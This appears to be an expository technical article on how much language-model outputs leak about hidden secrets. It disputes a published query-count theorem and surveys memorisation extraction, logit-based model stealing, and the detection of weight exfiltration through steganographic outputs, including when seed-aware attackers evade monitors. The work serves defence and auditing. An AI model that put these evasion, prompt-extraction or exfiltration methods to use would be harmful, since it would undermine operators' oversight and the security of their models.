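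These guarantees concern ratios, and the same ratio can be trivial or disastrous depending on what the observer wants. Alvim and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that prints one randomly chosen user's name and password. The program leaks 10 bits whether the observer wants the whole database or access to any one account. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which makes no practical difference, while the chance of getting into any one account rises from about 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

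Alvim and colleagues study both the ratio and the difference between an observer's chances of guessing a secret before and after seeing the output. The difference is more useful when the observer weighs the value of the secret against the cost of obtaining it. Issa and colleagues show that a maximal leakage of L bits can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most 1 − 2⁻ᴸ. One yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, so it can raise that chance by at most 50 percentage points.

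None of this shows that an observer needs more than one answer when the secret is a yes or no. They can already guess correctly half the time, and a single yes-or-no answer may double that chance, making them certain. Auditors often face questions of this kind, such as whether a company has replaced one model with another.

### A formula that promised to cover every case

Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem was meant to cover such questions along with all the others. In the terms used here, let I be the most information about the secret that any permitted query can yield, in bits. They state that any observer who wants an error of at most ε needs at least

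log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. They claim this for every secret, every set of prior probabilities and every strategy, including adaptive ones. If the formula were right, it would be very useful. A company could measure how many bits each reply leaks, choose an error it can tolerate and set a limit on queries accordingly. With a leakage of 0.1 bits, for instance, an observer would need at least 67 queries to reach an error of 1 percent.

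The theorem is false. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss and the service answers every query with the result, which meets all the theorem's conditions. Each answer carries 1 bit, so according to the formula an observer needs at least 7 queries for an error of 1 percent and at least 20 for an error of one in a million. But the observer knows the result after one query and is never wrong.

In the last steps of their proof, Kaneko and Baldwin mistake an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty for a lower limit on what the observer must have learned. They start from Fano's inequality, which for a fair coin gives a lower bound of 1 − h(P) on the information in the answers, where P is the error. They then observe that h(P) is less than log₂(1/ε) when the error is at most ε, which is correct for a yes-or-no secret if ε is below one half. So the n answers carry more than 1 − log₂(1/ε)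 bits. At an error of 1 percent, that bound is −5.6 bits, which rules nothing out. Instead, they conclude that the answers carry at least log₂(1/ε) bits.

Without this mistake, the argument gives

n ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

for a fair coin. The numerator approaches 1 as ε falls and never exceeds it. A fair coin contains one bit, so no observer has to collect more than one bit about it, however certain they want to be.

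An earlier step also fails for observers who adapt. The proof assumes that n answers carry at most nI bits, where I is calculated from what the observer believes at the start. But a query that yields little at the start can yield much more once the observer has learned something. Suppose a random secret has a 4-bit part and a 16-bit part. One query returns the 4-bit part. Each of sixteen other queries is tied to a different value of the 4-bit part, and returns the 16-bit part if that value is correct and "no" otherwise. At the start, the first query yields 4 bits and each of the others yields about 1.3 on average. An observer who asks for the 4-bit part first then knows which of the others to use, and has all 20 bits after two queries, although the proof allows at most 8. So C in the earlier bound has to hold whatever the observer has learned along the way. *The Query Channel* avoids the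 problem by using capacity, which is a maximum over all possible beliefs.

### Does noise rescue the formula?

Real models rarely answer as cleanly as the coin service, and only more answers can remove the doubts that a noisy answer leaves. Even so, observers can do much better than the formula allows.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a service runs model A or model B, and thinks both equally likely. A answers yes to a certain question 60 percent of the time, and B answers yes 40 percent of the time. The auditor asks it repeatedly in fresh conversations, so the answers are independent. One answer raises the auditor's belief in one of the models from 50 to 60 percent. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to h(0.4) = 0.971 bits, so the answer provides 0.029 bits of information. For an error of 1 percent, the formula gives log₂(100)/0.029, or 229 answers.

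The auditor could ask an odd number of times and choose A if most answers are yes. This majority vote needs about 133 answers to reach an error of 1 percent.

An auditor who can stop at any time needs even fewer answers. Each yes makes A 1.5 times as likely relative to B, and each no does the reverse, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the auditor stops when one count leads by 12, the odds in favour of the leading model are 1.5¹² to 1, or about 130 to 1, which means an error of 0.76 percent. The right model's lead grows by an average of 0.2 per answer, so the test takes about 59 answers on average. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

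The formula also fails when the auditor accepts an error of 50 percent. It still requires 35 answers, but the auditor can reach that error with no answers by tossing a coin.

The formula is close to correct in one case, when the auditor must fix the number of answers in advance and wants an extremely small error. The majority vote in this example then needs almost as many answers as the formula gives, within about 2 percent. It never needs more than the formula's number, so even here the formula estimates how many answers a particular method needs, not the minimum for all methods.

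### What the correct bounds look like

For two candidates, the right quantity is *relative entropy*, which measures how strongly an average answer from A points to A over B:

D(A‖B) = Σ A(y) log₂(A(y)/B(y)).

A(y) and B(y) are the probabilities that models A and B give answer y. If A says yes 60 percent of the time and B says yes 40 percent of the time, a yes adds 0.585 bits of evidence for A and a no subtracts the same amount. If A is the true model, each answer adds an average of 0.6 × 0.585 − 0.4 × 0.585 = 0.117 bits.

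An observer's verdict cannot separate A from B better than the transcript behind it. If the verdict has an error of at most ε whichever model is true, the observer must say "A" with a probability of at least 1 − ε under A and at most ε under B. The relative entropy between two such verdicts is at least (1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε). Each answer contributes D(A‖B) on average, so when A is true

average n ≥ (1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) / D(A‖B).

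At an error of 1 percent, the bound gives 55.5 answers, compared with 59 for the sequential test. The test needs slightly more because the lead must be a whole number and the required lead falls between 11 and 12, so the observer has to wait for a lead of 12. If the observer can choose among several questions, the bound uses the largest relative entropy among them.

For small errors, the numerator is close to log₂(1/ε), so Kaneko and Baldwin's formula has nearly the right numerator for two candidates, but it divides by I instead of D. When two equally likely candidates answer almost alike, D is about four times I, which is why the formula gives 229 when the true minimum is about 56. When they answer very differently, there is no limit to how many times larger D can be. The mutual information I can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no secret, but D is infinite if A gives an answer that B never gives,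 and a single answer can then settle the question.

The following table compares the results for an error of 1 percent.

| Secret and answers | Formula of Kaneko and Baldwin | Correct minimum | A method that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, answered exactly | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Two models that say yes 60% and 40% of the time | 229 | 55.5 on average | 59 on average |
| Four-digit PIN, "is it above x?" | 7 | 14 | 14 |

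In the last row, the formula gives a valid minimum, but only half the true one. It falls much further short for longer secrets. For the 50-token passage, Fano's inequality requires about 740 bits at a 1 percent chance of error, while the formula gives 6.6. A company that relied on the formula would set its limits more than a hundred times too low for the passage, and possibly too high for a yes-or-no secret.

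### Did the later version repair the theorem?

The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS has the same theorem and proof as the first version. The main difference is that the first version makes a general assumption at the start that answers are independent. The NeurIPS version assumes that answers are independent draws from one distribution, once the secret is fixed, only for secrets with many possible values or a continuous range of them.

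For a secret with K possible values, the paper derives the correct count under that assumption, ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1)/I. It then replaces the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which is valid only when K is large enough for the chosen error ε. At 1 percent error, about 211 equally likely values are enough. But if K stays fixed while ε falls, log₂(1/ε) eventually exceeds log₂K, and the formula becomes false again. The paper's summary still applies the formula to yes-or-no, many-valued and continuous secrets.

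A second theorem is supposed to show that Wald's sequential test matches the formula, so the minimum could not be higher. But its proof mistakenly uses relative entropy in place of mutual information. The main text equates I with the average of D(A‖B) and D(B‖A), which is 0.117 bits for the 60 and 40 percent models, while their mutual information is 0.029 bits. The appendix then redefines I as the average evidence per answer, which is relative entropy. With that definition, the appendix largely reproduces Wald's classical result, but it does not show that an observer needs log₂(1/ε)/I queries when I is mutual information.

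Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sharp transition, which neither proof contains. They write that an attack takes about 1/ε queries if replies leak almost nothing, and that even a small leak reduces this to log(1/ε). But if replies carry no information about the outcome of a fair coin flip, no number of queries can bring the error below one half.

The abstract on the conference's page for the paper still includes Kaneko and Baldwin's original claim. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, describes the bound as proved and tight and repeats the claim about a transition.

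### What the experiments found

The paper's experiments do not depend on the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, and the Maverick and Scout versions of Llama 4. The three tasks were to recover a hidden system prompt, to obtain a reply that an automatic classifier flags as harmful, and to recover a textbook article from its title after they had trained the model to forget it. They used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the harmful-reply task. They counted a recovered text as a success if it overlapped with the original by at least 80 percent on a standard measure, and stopped after 2,000 queries.

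The study compared four levels of disclosure in each task: the observer saw the reply alone, the reply with token scores, the reply with the model's reasoning, or all three. Some strategies adapted each query to earlier replies, and another only reworded a fixed set of requests.

To estimate I, they trained a small neural network to distinguish replies paired with their own success labels from mismatched pairs. The better a network can do this, the more information the reply must carry about the label. They used three versions of this method, all built on the language model RoBERTa, and took the highest estimate. Each version estimates a lower limit on the true information, because a network can miss a pattern but should not find a nonexistent one.

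Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the information per reply, I, on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information per reply halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive strategies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the fixed rewordings. According to the abstract, an observer needed about a thousand queries when seeing only the reply, about a hundred when also seeing token scores, and a few dozen when seeing the full reasoning.

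The paper's text says that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1 at the usual 0.05 threshold, but its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The discrepancy hardly matters, because that model's slope of −1.03 is so close to −1.

### What the fits can still support

A slope of −1 is good evidence that, for these models and adaptive strategies, the number of queries fell in proportion as the estimated leakage rose. It is not evidence for the disputed part of the theorem, because the correct bounds also predict a slope near −1 under suitable conditions. Fano's inequality gives a constant divided by I, and relative entropy is roughly proportional to I when two candidates answer almost alike. The formulas differ in how the number of queries depends on ε, which affects only the height of the line in a plot with a fixed target error.

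Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of the adaptive strategies they tried beat their theoretical minimum. But a minimum has to hold for every strategy, and the coin example shows that theirs does not.

The flat slopes for fixed rewordings are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to the paper, those strategies ignored the token scores, so disclosing the scores raised the estimate of I without changing the number of queries. That pushes the slope towards zero whether or not the theory is right. The comparison does illustrate that disclosed information helps only an observer who uses it.

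It is unclear what the estimates of I measure in the harmful-reply task, where a classifier reads the reply and decides whether it counts as a success. If the estimate pairs each reply with its own label, the text alone determines the label, so token scores or reasoning cannot add information about it. An increase in the estimate would then show only that the label became easier for the network to predict. The paper does not describe the pairing clearly enough to rule this out.

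Also, the theorem concerns an observer who guesses a fixed secret, while the experiments record how long it takes to get a certain kind of reply. An observer can get such a reply by luck without being able to predict anything about the model.

Finally, the estimates of I err on the low side, which makes the calculated number of queries too high. A company that used them to set a query limit would think itself safer than it is. MBZUAI's article calls the estimates "conservative but still approximations", but a cautious company would need an upper bound on leakage, such as the counting bound or a calculated maximal leakage.

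The results are still useful for comparing interfaces. They suggest that token scores and visible reasoning can each let an adaptive observer work much faster. A company could use the same method to rank its own disclosure settings against known strategies, but the result would not guarantee that nobody will succeed within a given number of queries.

### The formula in later work

In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (April 2026) used the formula to analyse how efficiently an observer can recover private details from an AI agent's memory. They rearranged it to limit the fall in log₂ of the failure rate to at most I per query. They plotted failure rates against the number of queries and read the slope as the number of bits each reply leaks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they report a slope above 1 bit per query, close to a reference limit of 1.5 bits that they chose from "empirical observations".

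But the slope measures how quickly repeated attempts succeed, not how much they leak. If each independent attempt works 70 percent of the time, the chance that all n attempts fail is 0.3ⁿ, and the slope is 1.7 bits per query whether a successful reply reveals one digit or an entire address book.

The results of Cui and colleagues imply a much higher leakage for long secrets. With GPT-5.4, a single reply led to a list of at most 20 candidates that contained the private detail in 69 percent of cases. Suppose the detail was a random ten-digit number. Without the reply, a list of 20 would have a 20 in 10 billion chance of containing it. The reply would have raised that chance by a factor of about 350 million, so by the "Miracle" theorem it must have been able to carry at least 28 bits. A company that planned for 1.5 bits per reply would expect an observer to need about 19 replies to learn that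 much, but one was usually enough.

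## What does random sampling hide, and what does it reveal?

When a service samples its answers at random, much of their variety comes from the sampler and reveals nothing about the model. Reducing the randomness can make each answer reveal more, or nothing at all, depending on which models the observer is trying to tell apart. An attacker who controls the server can also replace the random choices with deliberate ones, encoding nearly as much secret data in the answers as their entropy allows.

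### Where an answer's entropy comes from

The leakage from one answer is its entropy minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the secret. Sampling causes some of that remaining uncertainty, and ignorance about the rest of the model causes the remainder. If M is the whole deployed model, including the secret S, then for any query

H(Y) = I(S;Y) + I(M;Y | S) + H(Y | M).

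The first term is leakage about the secret, the second is information about everything else in the model, and the third is sampler noise. An observer who wants to recover a hidden prompt can use only the first term, while one who wants to copy the model can use only the first two.

Suppose an observer asks for a random number from 1 to 1,024. If every candidate model picks each number with equal probability, the answer has 10 bits of entropy, all of it noise. If there are instead 1,024 equally likely models and each always returns a different number from the others, the answer still has 10 bits of entropy, but it identifies the model. Measuring how varied the answers look to someone who doesn't know which model is deployed would not distinguish these cases. For the earlier pair of models that output yes 60 and 40 percent of the time, an answer has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.971 bits are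 noise.

Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling, apart from rounding errors. All the remaining entropy is information about the model, but an observer learns nothing more by repeating a question, because the answer is always the same. Sampled answers are noisier, but an observer can repeat the question and average out the noise.

### Lower temperature can raise or lower leakage

Greedy decoding separates the 60 and 40 percent models in one answer, since the first always says yes and the second always says no. If the two models instead give yes a probability of 60 and 70 percent, both always say yes under greedy decoding, and no number of answers to that question can separate them. Sampling at a temperature of 1 does separate them, but each answer gives the observer only 0.008 bits, and reaching an error of at most 1 percent takes about 200 answers on average.

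Lowering the temperature reduces both the entropy of the answer and the noise, so the leakage rises only while the noise falls faster than the entropy. The table gives the leakage per answer in bits for two equally likely candidates.

| Temperature | 60% against 40% | 60% against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

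For the 60 and 70 percent models, a moderate reduction in temperature helps the observer. At a temperature of 0.25, the models say yes about 84 and 97 percent of the time, so the gap is slightly wider and their answers are less noisy. At 0.1, both say yes more than 98 percent of the time, and the leakage has fallen back to its original level.

Nucleus sampling, another common way to limit randomness, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. Its effect can be more abrupt. With a threshold of 0.65, the 70 percent model always outputs yes, because that token alone reaches the threshold. The 60 percent model keeps both tokens, because yes alone falls short, so it still outputs no 40 percent of the time. The leakage jumps from 0.008 to 0.24 bits per answer. With a threshold of 0.5, both models always output yes and the leakage is zero.

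Noise protects a model only from observers who do not know the random numbers used to sample its answers. Suppose the service draws a number between 0 and 1 and says yes if it is below the model's probability of yes. An observer who knows the number can tell a model with a 60 percent probability of yes from one with a 70 percent probability whenever the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7. That happens one time in ten, so the average leakage is 0.1 bits per answer, more than 12 times the leakage when the number is unknown.

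### Does diversity govern leakage?

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the effect of randomness by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and the nucleus threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. In their three tasks, estimated leakage was lower and the number of queries was higher when output was less random. They conclude that the diversity of a model's output "directly governs leakage risk".

The table above shows that this is not a general rule. For both pairs of models, leakage rises as the temperature falls from 1 to 0.3, the range they tested. Their experiments also did not include greedy decoding, where leakage is at opposite extremes for the two pairs.

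Their result is still plausible for the tasks they chose. Observers in those experiments kept asking until they got the kind of reply they wanted. A lower temperature makes that reply more common if it is already the model's most likely one, but usually makes it rarer if it is unlikely. Each of their plotted points is an average over seven models, which could hide changes in opposite directions between models.

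Kaneko and Baldwin report that less diversity "shifts the clouds upward in parallel", so observers needed more queries at the same estimated leakage. This suggests that something besides leakage changed, because the points would have moved along a single line if the number of queries depended on leakage alone. A lower chance of getting the desired reply would explain the shift. Kaneko and Baldwin also call the rise in effort exponential, but under their own inverse law, halving the leakage only doubles the number of queries.

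### What it costs to estimate a probability

Auditors often want to know how frequently a model does something, such as give a dangerous answer to a certain question. If the true probability is p and the auditor takes M independent samples, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). Making that error at most a fraction η of p requires

M ≥ (1 − p) / (η² p).

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show why estimating a small probability takes so many samples. For a probability of 1 percent and a standard error of a tenth of that, the formula gives 9,900 samples. For a probability of 0.1 percent and the same relative error, it gives about 100,000. Even with that many samples, the estimate falls within a tenth of the true value only about two times in three.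 Seeing a 1 percent event at least once, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 300 samples.

Cooper and colleagues show that estimating the probability of a rare output can take many random samples. Their example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Meta's Llama 2 7B reproduces nearly word for word about 1 percent of the time. After 30 samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate ran from zero to more than 10 percent, and the estimate stabilized only after thousands of samples. They avoid most of this sampling by searching the model's most likely continuations, but the search needs token probabilities, which plain text does not include.

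The counting bound greatly overstates what such an auditor learns. It allows 9,900 yes-or-no answers to carry 9,900 bits. But if the samples are independent, the number of yeses contains all the information about p, and their order adds none. The count has 9,901 possible values, so the answers carry at most 13.3 bits about p. An extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits and takes a hundred times as many samples.

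An auditor with a narrower question can use fewer answers. Deciding whether the probability is 1 or 2 percent, with a 1 percent chance of error, takes at least 1,150 to 1,450 answers on average, depending on which is true.

### How many draws does a memorised passage take?

The same arithmetic applies to text that a model has memorised from its training data. If the model produces a passage with probability p each time it gets the preceding text, the passage takes 1/p draws on average to appear. The chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

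Researchers had usually measured memorisation with a single greedy answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss text that a model often produces. The researchers gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. For the next 36 tokens, the correct token was the model's first choice. The 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage there and never returned to it. Sampling produced all 50 remaining tokens 16.2 percent of the time.

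Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04 percent with enough draws. For Pythia 12B, the shares were 3.07 percent with greedy decoding and up to 16.07 percent with sampling.

With only a few draws, however, greedy decoding can reveal more. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 draws before the share of emails it was at least 50 percent likely to produce matched the share that greedy decoding produced. For a likelihood of at least 99.9 percent, it needed more than 169 draws. Greedy decoding produces a passage on the first try if every token is the model's first choice, while sampling may stray from the passage at any token. Which setting is safer therefore depends on how many draws the query limit allows an observer.

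Greedy tests can rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same dataset. When Hayes and colleagues used sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of draws they compared.

Exact matching also misses near-copies. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 13B reproduced another *Gatsby* passage exactly 14.3 percent of the time. Counting two slightly altered versions brought the total to at least 35.8 percent. For some passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a close copy exceeded 85 percent.

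After enough draws, a model might also produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by trying the method on emails outside Pythia's training data. After 500,000 draws, only 0.3 percent of these had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) deals with the same risk by counting only matches so long and close that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation.

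Sampling noise barely reduces the leakage of a long passage. The random 50-token passage from the earlier example contains about 748 bits. If one draw has a 1 percent chance of reproducing it, an observer who guesses whatever the model wrote has the same chance of being right, compared with 1 in 2⁷⁴⁸ before seeing the output. The min-entropy leakage is therefore at least 741 bits. The observer may still need to recognise the right draw among many wrong ones, but Hayes and colleagues point out that outside sources can confirm many sensitive details, such as phone and credit card numbers.

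### A definition based on the number of queries

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) turns the 1/p rule into a security standard. It calls a service (l, b)-*inextractable* if an output-only observer needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it produce any protected passage of l tokens. If the easiest passage appears with probability p under the best query and settings, b is log₂(1/p). The Pythia passage, at 16.2 percent, would limit b to 2.6. To be 95 percent sure of seeing a rare passage, an observer needs about three times the average number of draws.

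This standard covers even the passage that is easiest to extract, but an observer who would accept any protected passage has better odds than one seeking that passage alone. If a service protects a million passages and each needs at least 2³⁰ draws, a single draw could have up to about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one of them.

A test at one fixed setting can miss the worst case, because a setting that helps extract one passage may block another. Many services and tests restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens. A small k raises the probability of a passage made up of the model's top choices, but excludes any passage that contains a token ranked below k. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with k = 40 and found that the share of passages extracted levelled off at about 1.5 percent even with 100,000 draws, because the remaining passages contained tokens outside the top 40.

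Liu and colleagues therefore calculate a limit from the ranks of the correct tokens. A token that ranks third cannot have a probability above one third at any temperature, because two others are at least as likely. Multiplying these limits gives a maximum probability for the whole passage. In the Pythia passage, one token ranked second and the rest ranked first, so the maximum is one half. The actual probability may stay well below this, since an ordinary service applies one temperature to every token in a reply. When a token ranks below those whose probabilities the service shows, they use its ordinary probability instead of the limit, so their practical estimate is no longer a guaranteed maximum.

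The definition must also restrict the queries. An observer who already has a passage could paste it into a query and ask the model to repeat it, and almost any capable model would do so. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their main estimates by querying the model with only the text that precedes the passage.

### Why limits on distinguishing do not limit extraction

Companies often protect training data with a different kind of guarantee, called *differential privacy*. In its simplest form, it ensures that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. This limits how well anyone can distinguish a model trained with the record from one trained without it. Auditors check for such differences with membership inference, trying to tell whether a given text was in the training data.

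Liu and colleagues argue that a model can still output a passage even if a membership test fails or a formal bound limits how well anyone can distinguish versions trained with and without a particular record. Distinguishing the versions depends on the ratio of the passage's probabilities under each, while extracting the passage depends on how large its probability is. A famous sentence might appear half the time whether or not a particular copy was in the training data. The sentence then can't distinguish the two versions, but it takes only two draws on average to extract. Training on a record might instead raise a passage's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. Someone who could read the probabilities would easily notice the change, but an observer who sees only sampled text would in practice never see the passage.

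The formal proofs are weaker than these examples. They compare upper bounds on the two risks, but different bounds do not show that the risks differ. A trivial case does prove the main claim. A training method that ignores its data and always produces a model that recites one protected sentence is perfectly differentially private, yet anyone can extract the sentence with one query.

Differential privacy limits extraction when a text would be very unlikely without its training record. If a random ten-digit number appears in only one record, a model trained without that record would produce the number with an average probability of at most 1 in 10 billion per draw. With ε = 1, including the record can raise this to at most about 2.7 in 10 billion. The guarantee is much less useful for well-known books, standard legal wording and anything else the model could learn from other sources.

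The distinction may also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether membership tests predict extraction. In experiments with GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found a stronger link for tests that use the model's raw confidence in a text. The link was weaker for tests that adjust for how predictable the text is, because that adjustment turns a probability into something closer to a ratio.

Measures aimed directly at extraction had large effects. Liu and colleagues measured the share of passages from a set of books that they rated extractable from Llama 3.1 8B within about 4 billion draws. Instruction training and further training against verbatim copying reduced that share from 20 to 0.4 percent, and limiting what the interface returned reduced it further, to 0.03 percent.

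### When someone else controls the sampler

So far the service has sampled honestly, and its noise has hidden the model. Now suppose an attacker has taken over the server and wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice outside. The accomplice still sees only outputs, so the counting bound still applies, but the attacker can choose each answer based on the weights. Someone who knew the weights and the attacker's method could predict these choices, so the noise term in the entropy split disappears and nearly all the entropy becomes leakage.

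In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study how to detect an attacker smuggling out a model's weights in its answers. In principle, each token could carry about 17 bits, but the result would be gibberish that a simple filter could catch. If the answers must look normal, the attacker can send at most about as many bits per answer as a normal answer has entropy, and known methods come close to that limit. A service that allows more randomness in sampling therefore lets an attacker send more data.

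A company can remove most of that freedom by checking the answers. Computers draw "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the seed, the model and the query can repeat the computation. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a secure log records every query, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random selection of the queries. If the original server was honest, its tokens should match the rerun almost exactly.

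The match is not perfect, because graphics processors round their results and the order of additions can vary between runs. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2 percent of positions. The trusted server has to accept every token that rounding could plausibly explain. If it would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

Σₜ log₂|Aₜ|

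bits without raising suspicion. This is the counting bound again, with the accepted tokens in place of the whole vocabulary. A position with only one acceptable token carries nothing. If 2 percent of positions allowed two tokens and the rest allowed one, the average capacity would be 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find queries with more of these uncertain positions.

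The paper tests the approach on four open models with 500 real user prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it estimates that the check reduces the data an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the introduction gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower.

In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one. But the one-day figure assumes that every byte of outgoing text could carry a byte of the weights. Ordinary-looking text can carry much less, so an attacker who was already avoiding simple filters would need more than a day even without the check, and the check would slow them by less than a factor of 200.

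The estimate also holds only if the trusted server and the log are secure, the attacker cannot predict which answers the company will check, and no side channel exists. The check does not protect against ordinary observers, because honest answers pass it whatever they reveal about the model.

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave open how a company should combine the scores. A patient attacker could deviate so rarely that no single answer looks suspicious, while a company that reacts to every odd token will eventually raise a false alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose adding up evidence across answers. Their method measures how often honest answers contain mismatches that rounding does not easily explain, then raises a running score whenever such mismatches occur and lowers it when they do not.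 They set the alarm so that the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee requires the same model, computing set-up and mix of queries as in the honest sample.

They simulated attacks on four models, with 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each setting. When the attacker did not know the seeds and sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the monitor caught every attack sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no alarms on honest traffic. A simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token rated dangerous by the 2025 token scores missed all these attacks and flagged every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed that rule, so the comparison mainly shows the value of combining evidence.

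Attackers who knew the seeds were harder to catch, because they could make their deviations resemble rounding errors. The monitor caught every attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of that model had three times as many mismatched tokens, which made the attacker's deviations harder to distinguish from ordinary mismatches.

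At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about 260 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times the minimum for an unmonitored server. The monitor would also have far more than 250 answers to gather evidence from. Small secrets are much more exposed, since honest answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens, and 250 answers of that length could carry roughly 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

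## What do exposed probabilities add to plain text?

Exposed probabilities give an observer more information per answer than plain text and remove sampling noise, so an observer can learn from one answer what would otherwise take thousands. In 2024, two research groups used them to measure the size of hidden layers in commercial models, and one group recovered the last layer of two models. Hidden prompts and short secrets can also leak through plain text because they are small.

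### How large is one answer?

The table gives the most that one answer can carry if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every score takes up 16 bits.

| What the service returns | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|
| A hard label with three options | 1.6 |
| One sampled token | 16.6 |
| The 20 likeliest tokens with their log-probabilities | 650 |
| The logits of all 100,000 tokens | 1,600,000 |

In the third row, the names of the 20 tokens carry up to 332 bits and their scores up to 320. A service can send such a list with every token, so a 1,000-token reply could carry up to 650,000 bits, compared with 16,600 for the text alone.

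Scores also contain no sampling noise. The deployed model and the text so far determine them, so the noise term in the entropy split is zero, apart from rounding. Telling apart the two models that answer yes 60 and 70 percent of the time took about 200 sampled answers, and greedy decoding hid the difference. If the service shows log-probabilities, one query is enough, because one model returns −0.51 for "yes" and the other returns −0.36.

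Exposed probabilities save more samples when the output is rare. An auditor needs 9,900 samples to estimate a probability of 1 percent with a standard error of a tenth of its value. A log-probability given to four decimals determines the same probability to within 0.005 percent of its value, and sampling would take about 40 billion draws to reach a standard error that small. This works only for tokens whose log-probabilities are listed, and a list of 20 omits all the rest.

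The scores themselves can still contain some noise. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found that OpenAI's service returned slightly different scores when they repeated a query, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They treated each response as one of a few fixed versions and identified the version from the gap between its two highest scores.

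### A few thousand numbers behind 100,000 scores

A full list of logits contains much less information than its length suggests. The model computes all of them by multiplying W by g(p), a hidden vector of h numbers, where h is the model's width. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the 4,096 numbers in g(p) determine all 100,000 logits.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows what follows from this. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden vector (a, b) then produces the four logits

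(a, b, a + b, 2a − b).

The third score is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Three queries might give these results:

| Query | Hidden vector | Logits the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The third answer equals the second minus the first. Every later answer will also be a combination of the first two, because all possible answers lie in a two-dimensional plane within the four-dimensional space of logits. The *rank* is the size of the largest set of answers in which none is a combination of the others. As an observer collects more answers, the rank rises to 2 and stops there, which reveals that the model's width is 2.

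The same two answers reveal the last layer's matrix W up to an unknown linear transformation. Putting them side by side as columns gives a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix is W·G, where the columns of G are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The observer knows the product but not G, so they can't determine W itself.

Real services return log-probabilities, if they return scores at all. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. These differences therefore still lie in a space of at most h dimensions.

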